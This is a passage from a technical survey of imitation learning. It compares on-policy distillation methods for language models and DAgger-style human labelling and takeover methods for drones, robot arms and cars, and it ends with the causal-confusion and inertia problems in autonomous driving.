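The same report cites measurements by Qwen3's developers. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Distillation used about a tenth of the GPU hours, but these results don't show how it compares with more training on teacher text.

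Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues compared on-policy methods with training on fixed text and favoured fixed text. Their method trains the student on the teacher's text, combining the teacher's full probabilities and the single token it wrote as targets at each position. Across seven teacher–student pairs, it outperformed on-policy baselines in reasoning and coding, with 9.7 times less training compute.

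Adding the single-token target made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but reduced exposure bias more. The researchers explain that some tokens must be exact, such as a plus or minus sign in a calculation. The single-token target discourages risky alternatives there, so the student is less likely to stray from familiar text. This result casts doubt on whether on-policy distillation always takes less compute.

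Most of the 2026 experiments use small Qwen models and maths tests. Robert and Qader warn that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models, and that one AIME question changes a score by more than three points. Small differences between methods therefore need to be confirmed with repeated runs and tests on other models.

### Poor advice on derailed text

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by treating it as arithmetic and overlooking that the ice melts. The teacher model gives low probability to the tokens that begin this mistake, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the text before it. The teacher's probabilities predict how a text will continue, which may differ from how it should continue. The problem resembles the racing example, in which the expert advises how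 best to drive along the muddy track.

This training can reinforce a student's mistakes. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained a capable student only on problems it had failed. The student's divergence from the teacher fell during training, but so did its accuracy on new problems. The training loss did not reveal the problem, just as it does not reveal a human expert's consistent errors.

The quality of the teacher's advice depends on how much of the answer the student has already written. In *O²PD* (2026), the teacher solved 85.8% of a set of maths problems by itself and the student solved 73.8%, but when the teacher had to finish the student's answers, its accuracy fell as the student's part grew longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline when the student had already made a mistake. If the student starts repeating itself, the teacher may predict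 the same repetition, and the training signal then disappears (*Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, 2026).

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested which parts of an answer are worth labelling. Training on only the first 30% of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, but training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. For the drifting car, by contrast, the expert's late corrections are among the most useful labels.

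The paper's remedy gives less weight to later tokens when the two models have already disagreed a lot. For one student, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten training steps. The advantage shrank to 1.7 points by the end of training, so the main benefit was faster learning.

Very large penalties can also make training unstable, because a few tokens can dominate an update. If student B gives "multiply" a probability of 0.40 but the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is −12.9 instead of −3.00. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies, starting from a student that averaged 41.3% on three maths tests.

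| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.3% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 46.8% |
| Limit on the size of penalties | 47.9% |
| TrOPD | 49.9% |
| Forward KL on the teacher's likeliest tokens only | 1.4% |

TrOPD, the paper's own method, keeps a token's ordinary reward with probability q/p, or always if q is larger than p. When it doesn't keep the reward, it trains on forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens. In the original example, student B's "multiply" would keep its reward only 5% of the time. Using forward KL for every token ruined the student, but using it only for strong disagreements helped.

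Another approach, used in *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), is to train the teacher by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers when continuing text that the student began, and then use it for ordinary on-policy distillation.

### Letting the teacher take over

A teacher can also step in and write part of the answer. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the student reasons until the average probability the teacher assigns to one of the student's steps falls below a threshold. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, because several continuations may be reasonable there.

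The program then looks back for the step where this probability dropped most sharply, because the original mistake may be several steps old. The teacher continues from the text before that step. The training example keeps the student's mistaken reasoning and adds the teacher's correction after it, so the student can learn to recover. This method raised reasoning scores by about 3% on average. Replacing every doubtful token immediately would give the teacher cleaner text to continue from, but the training examples would contain fewer of the student's own mistakes.

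These runs consist only of reasoning. An agent's run also includes results from tools, so one poor search query can change what the model reads next. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching repeatedly. The teacher models scored the agents' runs but did not take control.

The researchers trained the same student with two teachers and tested it on five sets of questions. Their main measure was F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. On-policy distillation raised the average F1 from 47.8 to 49.6 with one teacher and from 45.2 to 48.4 with the other. With the first teacher, the share of exactly correct answers fell slightly, from 30.3% to 30.1%.

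### Asking the teacher only once

Running a large teacher throughout training takes a lot of compute, so Wu, Han and Cai (2026) collect its labels only once in *Lightning OPD*. The student first trains on the teacher's text, then generates a fixed set of answers, and the program stores the teacher's probability for each token. In DAgger's terms, the expert labels only the runs of the first cloned policy.

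An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way reached 69.9% on AIME 2024 in 30 GPU hours, while standard on-policy distillation took 120 for comparable results. The method relies on the student changing little during this stage, so that the stored answers still resemble what it would write. The same teacher must have written the text for the first stage.

Sun and colleagues found that this method made their search agents worse than before. Average F1 fell from 47.8 to 44.5 with one teacher and from 45.2 to 42.1 with the other. The three-token example shows a possible reason. Suppose student A wrote "subtract", and the program stored only the teacher's probability for that word, 0.49. Student A has to lower its own probability from 0.96 to match, but the stored number doesn't specify how to divide the rest between the other two words. The student could split it equally, which would raise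 "multiply" from 0.02 to about 0.25. A live teacher would penalize the student once it started writing "multiply" more often, but the stored answers cannot provide this correction.

Their alternative, DistOPD, stores the probabilities of several likely tokens at selected positions, along with the total for all the others.

| Method | F1, first teacher | F1, second teacher | Training GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
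| Starting model | 47.8 | 45.2 | – |
| Live teacher | 49.6 | 48.4 | 168.1 and 146.0 |
| Lightning OPD | 44.5 | 42.1 | 16.7 and 13.6 |
| DistOPD | 50.5 | 49.5 | 17.2 and 13.8 |

On these tasks, richer labels from a single round of queries worked at least as well as having a teacher available throughout training, so the teacher was still needed, but only for that round. This may not hold if training changes the student so much that it reaches very different states.

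### Teachers that have seen the answer

On-policy self-distillation needs no larger model because the teacher is a copy of the student that also receives extra information, such as a worked solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced this version and keeps the copy fixed while the student learns. The student writes an answer without seeing the solution, and the teacher scores it with the solution in its prompt.

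According to Robert and Qader, the method matched or outperformed a standard form of reinforcement learning on maths while generating far less text. One student model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to a peak of 43.9% during training and finished at 41.1%.

A teacher that is given the solution is a privileged expert, and its extra information can leak into the labels. It doesn't need to explore or check its work, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to omit these words too, although it still needs to explore and check. Robert and Qader report relative performance losses of up to 17% for models trained to reason at length.

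The kind of extra information the teacher sees also matters. In one comparison, a student scored 59.5 on a test of general knowledge when its teacher saw the final answer, and 63.0 when the teacher saw nothing extra. Giving the teacher step-by-step hints that left out the calculations raised the score to 71.3. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that self-distillation improved maths and coding only under narrow conditions. In other cases, answers grew longer with no benefit, or performance declined steadily or collapsed completely.

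*PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect informed teacher may teach nothing. Suppose a student must write ten identical binary digits but chooses each at random, so it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position. If the teacher wrote the answer itself, it would always succeed. But the student must choose each digit without access to the last one, and whatever it has written so far, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often, so the best it can learn is to keep choosing at random.

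In models that process images, leakage may show up as answers that don't depend on the relevant part of the image. *CV-OPD* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) tested a model whose teacher had seen a close-up of that part of each image. The model still answered 43.5% of questions correctly when that part was blacked out, and 48.7% when it was covered with noise. Before distillation, it had scored 42.4% and 42.9%, so most of its ability to guess came from earlier training. The 5.8-point increase with noise is better evidence of a learned shortcut than the 1.1-point increase with black masking.

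*Knowing When to Teach* (2026) found that even teachers given extra information increasingly followed the student's faulty reasoning as errors accumulated.

### When no teacher is available

The developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to use as a teacher, but an earlier version of the same model can still help to restore lost skills. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on company documents, its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised it to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. Reinforcement learning can also produce a specialised teacher, but then the difficult learning has to happen before distillation begins.

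*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that the teacher must have capabilities that are new to the student, and that the two models must reason in compatible ways. A model can score higher than the student on tests and still not be a useful teacher.

In other cases a stronger teacher model exists, but its owner does not reveal its token probabilities. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues note that developers can then train on tokens sampled from the teacher. This is straightforward when the teacher writes the whole answer. Labelling a student's own answer is harder, because the service must accept the student's partial text and supply the next token. A 1,000-token answer could require 1,000 separate requests, whereas a teacher with accessible probabilities can label the whole answer in one pass. People can't easily replace the teacher, since they have no token probabilities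 to give and usually rate a chatbot's answer as a whole.

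## Experiments with human experts

A human expert in DAgger chooses actions that the machine does not carry out. The expert can usually tell which way to steer a drifting car, but has to judge when and how far to turn without feeling the car respond. The learner's mistakes also lead to situations that skilled drivers have rarely practised getting out of.

### How labels go wrong

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, measured these errors with 34 people in a driving simulator. The participants watched twelve recorded runs of a car heading for a large orange ball, and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done. A planning program had computed the best path from every point, so the researchers knew the right steering angle at each moment. Some participants turned the wheel too far and others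 not far enough, and some turned it too late and others too early.

Each person's errors were consistent enough for a neural network to learn and partly correct them. On a run held out of training, the network improved the labels by 63%. Consistent errors harm DAgger because they do not average out. However, this correction requires a set of runs with known right answers, and Schrum and colleagues did not train a driving policy with the improved labels.

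### Ten people and a robot arm

Laskey and colleagues tested whether labelling problems affect the trained robot's performance. Ten students, who knew robotics but not the algorithms, taught a robot arm to separate one fibreboard block from a cluster of four. The arm could only rotate at its base and extend or retract, and a neural network chose both movements from an overhead camera image. An attempt succeeded if the centre of at least one block ended up 10 centimetres or more from the centres of all the others.

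The students first gave 20 demonstrations by steering the arm with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one policy and labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, in two rounds of 20, to train another. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and indicated the right movement with a mouse, while an on-screen overlay showed how large that movement would be. Each policy therefore learned from 60 runs, and the session took about two hours per person. In 30 test attempts per policy, the policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with DAgger about 40%.

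Part of the reason may be that the robot's own runs required harder movements, such as backing away from the blocks or changing direction sharply. The networks trained with DAgger also made larger errors on held-out runs by the same student, with 3.4 millimetres against 2.1 in extension and 0.014 radians against 0.009 in rotation. Either difficult movements or inconsistent labels could have caused the larger errors.

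In a second test, of the labels alone, five of the students steered the arm through five demonstrations each, then tried to reproduce their own actions with the labelling tool. The correlation between labels and actions was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. Unfamiliar situations cannot explain the mismatch, because the students had reached these states themselves. A uniform tendency to exaggerate cannot explain it either, because the correlation would still be 1. However, pooling students who exaggerate by different amounts would lower the correlation.

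This pilot study used one task and one labelling tool, and its correlations come from 25 runs. It shows that DAgger can do worse than plain demonstrations when people provide the labels, but the size of the gap could be quite different with another tool or task.

### A drone among trees

An earlier experiment got useful labels by changing how the person gave them. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, taught a 420-gram drone to fly between trees using one cheap camera. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and the learner, a linear function of image features, set only how fast it moved left or right. A pilot flew the drone in the first of three rounds, then used a joystick to label the drone's own flights.

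Because the drone did not respond to the joystick, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and the drone's performance could fall quickly once the learner copied these turns. The researchers therefore drew a line on the camera image that slid left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go. The pilot also reacted late because the drone's next move was hard to predict, so the researchers let the pilot label a recording played at a third of its real speed.

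Crashes remained a problem, so the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing. As a result, the data left out some states the learner would have reached. According to Ross and colleagues, DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can represent a policy that stays within the region where the pilot lets it fly.

In an indoor test with artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds. The researchers then trained and tested the drone in a park and a dense forest.

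| | Park | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | 1 per 12 × 12 m | 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Distance per failure, final policy | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| The same, without failures due to foliage or the camera's narrow view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
| Distance per failure, human pilot | no failure in over 220 m | about 80 m |

At these rates, the final test flights (800 metres in the park and 400 in the forest) would contain only about 16 and 10 failures. Trees outside the camera's view and branches barely visible in its images caused 61% of failures in the park. Better labels would have prevented few of these, since the learner lacked the information it needed.

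The researchers did not train a comparison policy on the same amount of ordinary piloting, so the experiment shows that a person can label well enough for DAgger to work, but not that DAgger did better than cloning. The conditions were also easier than in the robot-arm study. The pilot had to give one number instead of two, and the learner was a simple linear model, the type for which DAgger had the advantage in Laskey and colleagues' grid-world experiments. The forest training flights lasted only about 13 minutes at full speed, but with slow replay, a task that needs ten hours of runs would take thirty hours to label.

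### Taking over the controls

Even with slow replay, the pilot never feels the drone respond. In a takeover, a human takes the controls until they choose to hand them back, so every recorded action has a real effect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced a training method based on takeovers. "HG" stands for "human-gated", because the human decides who is in control.

Kelly and colleagues object to DAgger's random mixing of expert and learner for the same reason. A driver whose commands take effect only at some steps experiences something like a delay in the controls. People are sensitive to such delays and often overcorrect. In aircraft, a pilot's repeated overcorrections can cause oscillations.

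HG-DAgger works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges the situation unsafe, the expert takes the wheel and steers the car back to a safe state. The program records states and actions only during this time.
4. The expert hands control back and the policy drives on.
5. At the end of the round, add the recorded pairs to all earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

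The test of HG-DAgger used a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. The learner received distances, speed and heading instead of camera images. HG-DAgger, DAgger and further cloning all started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels, and each added five rounds of about 2,000 labels. HG-DAgger added fewer in its last round because the policy seldom needed help by then.

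In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than behavioural cloning or DAgger. DAgger's policies became unstable in later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse as the human's share of control shrank. The team also trained policies on a real car, with a safety driver on board and simulated obstacles. In roughly a kilometre of test driving per method, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The researchers caution that this was too little driving for firm statistical conclusions.

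The comparison may also be biased in favor of HG-DAgger. Under DAgger, the expert's share of decisions began at 85% and was still 44% in the fifth round, whereas in the original DAgger experiments, dropping it to zero after the first round often worked best. The expert also had to label in real time without the aids the drone pilot had. The researchers matched the methods by number of labels, which understates the expert's work in HG-DAgger because the expert has to watch all the driving between takeovers.

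The method depends on that attention. Kelly and colleagues state that it is unsuitable wherever the human cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. The drifting car moves 35 centimetres sideways per second and starts 85 centimetres from the lane marking, so an instructor who takes the wheel after two seconds catches it with 15 centimetres left, but half a second later it would already have crossed.

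### What a takeover leaves out

In those two seconds, the policy output 20 steering angles. DAgger would have recorded the right angle for each of those moments, starting with the first, when a slight correction was enough. The takeover data includes none of these right angles, because recording begins when the instructor grabs the wheel, and by then the car is 70 centimetres off centre.

The car then passes through smaller offsets on its way back, but it is pointing towards the centre of the lane. The dataset still has no example of a car that is 20 centimetres off and pointing outwards, so the learner may learn to rescue the car late without learning to correct it early. The dataset also lacks the states that the learner would have reached next.

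The actions recorded during a takeover are likely to be more accurate than labels given from video, because the instructor steers, sees the effect and adjusts. The data also show a complete recovery by someone in control. Takeovers require less effort from the expert too, who does nothing while the learner drives acceptably.

However, a low training loss is weaker evidence of good performance in HG-DAgger than in DAgger, because DAgger's guarantee concerns the learner's error over all the states it reaches, while HG-DAgger measures error only in states where a human chose to act. Long stretches without a takeover suggest that the human found the driving good enough. Schrum and colleagues describe Expert Intervention Learning, a 2020 method by Spencer and colleagues that learns from these stretches as well as from the interventions. Safety drivers on public roads produce both kinds of data.

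### Letting the machine decide when to ask

A person doesn't have to watch every run if a program can predict when the learner needs help. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) proposed SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold, set to 2.5% of the full steering range. When the network predicts a larger difference, the expert takes control and the program records the expert's actions. Otherwise the learner drives and nobody labels anything.

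In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger used 70,000 labels over three rounds. DAgger collected up to 390,000 states in each round, so it would have needed up to 1.17 million labels to cover them all. At the simulator's 30 decisions per second, SafeDAgger's labels amount to about 39 minutes of expert driving, while DAgger's could amount to almost 11 hours. SafeDAgger's choice of states also helped it learn. When Zhang and Cho trained DAgger on a random 70,000 of the states it had collected, it learned more slowly than SafeDAgger, whose final policy completed every test lap.

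The expert was a program, which can take the wheel instantly, but a person who has been doing something else needs time to understand the situation. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted the difference one second ahead, with similar results. A second is still short notice for a driver who was not watching the road.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains a group of networks on the same data and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The networks tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones, which are more likely to be dangerous if the expert normally avoids danger. The learner acts only when uncertainty is low and its average action is close to the expert's. Checking closeness alone is not enough, because the learner may match the expert by chance in an unfamiliar state.

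EnsembleDAgger makes training safer but does not save labour. Its second check needs the expert's action for comparison, and *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that the expert supplies one at every time step. This was no burden for Menda and colleagues, who used programs as experts. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) aims more directly to reduce human labour. Its robot asks for help when a state is novel or risky, and the number of requests is kept within a budget. The two triggers cover different cases, since a robot may have seen a narrow slot many times and still be likely to jam a part in it.

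The learner can also wait until a run is over to ask the expert for labels. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) tests this approach on simulated tasks. The expert labels only the states where versions of the learner disagree most. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, DADAgger matched DAgger with a tenth of the queries, though neither method reached the expert's score. The learner still had to complete as many runs as with DAgger, so the method saves only labels.

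All of these triggers can miss a confident mistake. Haridas and colleagues found that the networks sometimes agreed on a wrong action, so the program never requested help and the learner could repeat the error round after round. In one experiment that began without any data, 30 of 50 rounds failed in similar ways. A human observer would notice a car leaving the road even if its networks were confident. *Physical AI* notes more generally that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

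However, the human's judgement can improve a trigger. During training, Kelly and colleagues recorded how much their networks disagreed each time the human took over, and used the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold for doubt. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started from states above the threshold as when it started from states below it.

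### Corrections for large robot models

Takeovers now also help train vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained such a model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso with two robot arms. After learning from demonstrations, the robots practised the tasks, sometimes alone and sometimes with a human operator who could take over, as in HG-DAgger.

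The training method, RECAP, combines these corrections with reinforcement learning. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain to complete the task. The program compares this prediction with the progress that follows each action, and typically tags about 40% of the practice data as positive and the rest as negative. Human corrections always receive a positive tag. The model trains on all the actions and their tags. In use, its input includes the positive tag, so it is more likely to produce actions like those that led to good progress.

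| Task | Practice runs without corrections | Practice runs with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than twice as many items per hour, about half as many failures |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Over 90% success, more than twice as many drinks per hour |
| Box assembly | 1,200 | 720 | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |

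Amin and colleagues report the number of runs, not the hours of human work. If each corrected run lasted as long as the tests allowed (200 seconds for an espresso, 500 for a piece of laundry and 600 for a box), operators would have supervised roughly 24 hours of espresso-making, 40 of laundry and 120 of box assembly. People also had to reset the robots' surroundings and judge whether each run had succeeded.

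No experiment separates the effect of the corrections from that of the robots' own practice. The T-shirt policy improved without corrections, which were left out partly because the policy was already so close to the operators' speed that they found it hard to correct. In another test, training removed a specific fault, folding a shirt with the collar facing down, and the robot then succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this result to reinforcement learning alone, but its appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for the same test, so the corrections may also have contributed.

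Amin and colleagues themselves consider corrections insufficient because taking over disrupts the run, even expert operators correct inconsistently, and a correction does little for finer qualities such as speed. They think takeovers are best for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not have found alone. Reinforcement learning can then refine the details and, unlike imitation, make the robot faster than the people who taught it.

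Always tagging corrections as positive assumes that operators make good ones. *BEE* (2026) drops this assumption, based on the observation that human corrections are reliable in some dimensions of a movement and variable in others. An operator who guides a plug into a socket, for example, might align it the same way every time but push it in at different speeds. BEE trains a model to predict both the correction a human would make and how consistent it would be in each dimension. The robot's policy must then stay close to the human where corrections are consistent, and reinforcement learning has more freedom where they vary.

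BEE succeeded in an average of 91.2% of attempts across three real tasks and one simulated task, while two other methods with the same amount of practice data averaged 57.5% and 42.1%. It also needed the fewest human interventions on all three real tasks. The students who labelled the robot arm's runs gave labels that matched their own actions much better for rotation than for extension.

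## Driving on public roads

Companies have recorded plenty of human driving for behaviour cloning, but each of DAgger's five conditions is hard to meet on a public road. A car's mistakes in traffic can hurt people who never agreed to take part in its training, whereas a robot arm that fails to separate two blocks hurts nobody, and the operator can set the blocks up again.

### The five conditions in traffic

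California's rules give an idea of what an unfinished policy may do. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the safety driver has to monitor the road, the vehicle and the driving system, and be able to take over immediately. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

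DAgger needs the policy to carry on after a mistake, but a safety driver must not let the car cross a lane marking to see what it does next. In *Iterative Imitation Policy Improvement for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) wanted to apply DAgger to city traffic but judged such runs expensive and dangerous, so they used simulated runs with a planning program as the expert.

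The drivers recorded in a log are usually unavailable to label new states. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They had the cars' paths but not the drivers' commands, so they computed the steering and acceleration that would have produced each path. Nobody can ask those drivers what they would have done if the car had been half a metre further to the left. A company could hire other drivers to answer, but they may have different habits, which would give the learner conflicting labels for similar states.

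The amount of labelling is another obstacle. One hour of driving at ten decisions a second needs 36,000 labels. A person who labels by turning a wheel while a recording plays needs one hour at full speed, or three hours at the reduced speed the drone pilot used. If each label took ten seconds of thought, the work would take 100 hours. Every round of DAgger also adds new runs to label.

Yin and colleagues had more than 500,000 frames from their simulated runs. Even their planning program would have needed weeks to label them all, so they labeled only a small share, mainly the moments before a crash. The robotaxi company Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars drive over four million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles per hour and ten labels per second, that would be 200,000 hours of driving and 7.2 billion labels each week.

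Labels given without control of the car are also unreliable. The earlier experiments showed this for steering, and traffic adds to the problem because other road users respond to what the car does. If a labeller presses the brake during a replay, the gap to the car in front keeps closing because the learner did not brake, so the labeller may press harder than any driver would need to.

A collision cannot be undone, so in the worst case DAgger's bound is no better than behavioral cloning's quadratic bound. Most small driving errors are easy to correct, and the ones that can't be corrected occur in the few seconds before a crash. Labels from those seconds would be the most valuable, but collecting them requires leaving the learner in control when doing so is least acceptable.

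Finally, the learner may be unable to copy the expert's answers. A driver may slow down after hearing a siren, catching a pedestrian's eye or remembering that a nearby school finishes at three. The learner's inputs may include none of this. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras are not enough and that cars also need radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. These sensors can detect things a driver would miss, but they do not record why the driver acted.

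### Cars that keep braking and cars that never start

The habit of repeating the last action can keep a car braking after a single error, yet it scores very well on recorded data. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. At ten decisions a second, the rule "repeat the last action" is wrong at only two of the 600 decisions in each minute, when braking starts and when it ends. The rule is right 99.7% of the time, but a car that followed it would never start to brake by itself.

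A policy can learn this rule even when the previous action is not one of its inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes. A network with the dashboard hidden has to learn from the view through the windscreen, and drives better.

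De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks had the same design, but one also received the car's recent path. That network predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99 for the other. But when the networks drove, the one given the path averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The collision counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.7 for the network given the path.

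*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a related fault, called the inertia problem, in a network that drove in the CARLA simulator. The network received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, the log contains about 300 decisions at zero speed, and the driver presses the accelerator only at the last one. Zero speed therefore predicts "do not accelerate" almost perfectly, and the learner tends to stay stopped once it has stopped for any reason.

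The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations by a program with full knowledge of the scene. They attributed a failure to inertia when the car did not finish its trip and had stood still, without using the accelerator, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures rose with more training data, and in most conditions the networks trained on only ten hours performed best. The extra hours mostly repeated common situations, which strengthened the misleading pattern.

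The network needs the speed input to judge when to accelerate or brake, so Codevilla and colleagues kept it and also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This second task encourages the network to use visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space and traffic lights. The table shows the share of trips completed without a collision.

| Traffic | Training conditions, without speed prediction | Training conditions, with it | New town and weather, without it | New town and weather, with it |
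|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

The second task helped in every condition, but some cars still got stuck. Chance also affected the results. Two networks differed only in their random seed, but one crashed more often and the other tended to stop when there was no danger.

Prakash and colleagues, who used the same network design, traced most collisions and red-light violations to too little braking. A rule that prolongs whatever the car is already doing could make a moving car brake too late and a stationary one start too late. But the insufficient braking could also have other causes, such as failing to notice a pedestrian.

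### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

De Haan and colleagues call the underlying problem causal confusion. The learner mistakes an effect of the expert's action, such as the dashboard light, for its cause. A pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake no matter who is driving, but the light reliably indicates when to brake only while the expert is driving.

Their remedy is to find out which inputs the expert responds to. They train one network to act with any combination of its inputs hidden. With three inputs (pedestrian, traffic light and dashboard light), there are eight combinations, and with n inputs there are 2ⁿ. The method then looks for the best combination in one of two ways:

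- **Expert queries.** The program lets a mixture of these policies act and picks out the states where they disagree most. One such state might have a pedestrian ahead and the dashboard light off. Policies that rely on the light would drive on, while those that rely on the pedestrian would brake. The expert's answer shows which group is right.
- **Reward.** The program runs the policy with different inputs hidden and records the total reward of each run. It then uses linear regression to estimate whether each input helps or harms.

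The researchers tested this on simple tasks, deliberately adding the previous action to the inputs. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, both versions recovered much of the lost performance. The query version earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to match it on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The query version needs fewer because it uses the answers only to identify the right inputs, while DAgger uses them to teach the whole task.

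In three Atari games, however, reward helped but expert queries did not. The method also works best when each input describes one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the score with expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A camera image also mixes many things, so a separate network first has to split it into distinct factors. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their method only in artificial settings simpler than real driving.

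*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer and colleagues, 2021) disputes this diagnosis and attributes the problem to covariate shift. The disagreement is about what counts as a confounder, a variable that influences two others and makes the link between them misleading. De Haan and colleagues identify the previous state and action as the confounder, but Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner could observe both. They accept that a cause the learner cannot observe would be a real confounder, and that no amount of data would then be enough. The siren and the pedestrian's glance could be such causes.

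Much of this dispute is about terms. Both sides describe a learner that relies on an input whose relationship to the right action changes once the learner is driving. They disagree about whether better data would solve the problem, and Spencer and colleagues argue that it would if the data covered every state and the model were good enough. However, human drivers rarely sit on an empty road with the brake pressed, so even a very long log has few examples of a driver releasing the brake there. Codevilla and colleagues' results suggest that recording more ordinary driving does not supply enough of these examples.

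*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case in which a learner can reproduce part of the correct answer exactly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. According to the paper, each known form of the problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. The paper calls expert queries a general but expensive remedy.

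### When nobody can answer

When there is no expert to ask, the remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the problem is causal confusion, the engineer should find the misleading input and hide it. De Haan and colleagues recognise that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner gets into, and for such cases they offer a version of their method that uses rewards instead of expert queries. But this version has to run many poor policies, which would still not be permitted on a public road, so the engineer would need a simulator.

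*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) presents a method that needs neither expert queries nor reward. It varies the state in which demonstrations begin and uses the results to decide which inputs to hide. A company could do something similar on a test track by having drivers start from chosen speeds and positions, but it could not change how its existing logs began. The method has so far been tested only on CartPole and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Hiding an input can also do harm, since driving control depends on the car's speed, and the previous action can help keep the driving smooth.

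If the problem is covariate shift, the learner can keep all its inputs, but the training data have to represent the states it will reach. Spencer and colleagues' ALICE methods use a simulator to reweight the demonstrations toward those states. Suppose a learner spends 2% of its time stopped for no reason, and human drivers spend 0.01%. Each human example of moving off again would then need 200 times the normal weight, so a few unusual examples could strongly affect the result. If the logs contained no such examples, reweighting could not help.

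Under either diagnosis, the engineer needs something besides logs. Lu and colleagues used rewards in simulation and reduced failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with imitation alone.

### Takeovers and disengagement reports

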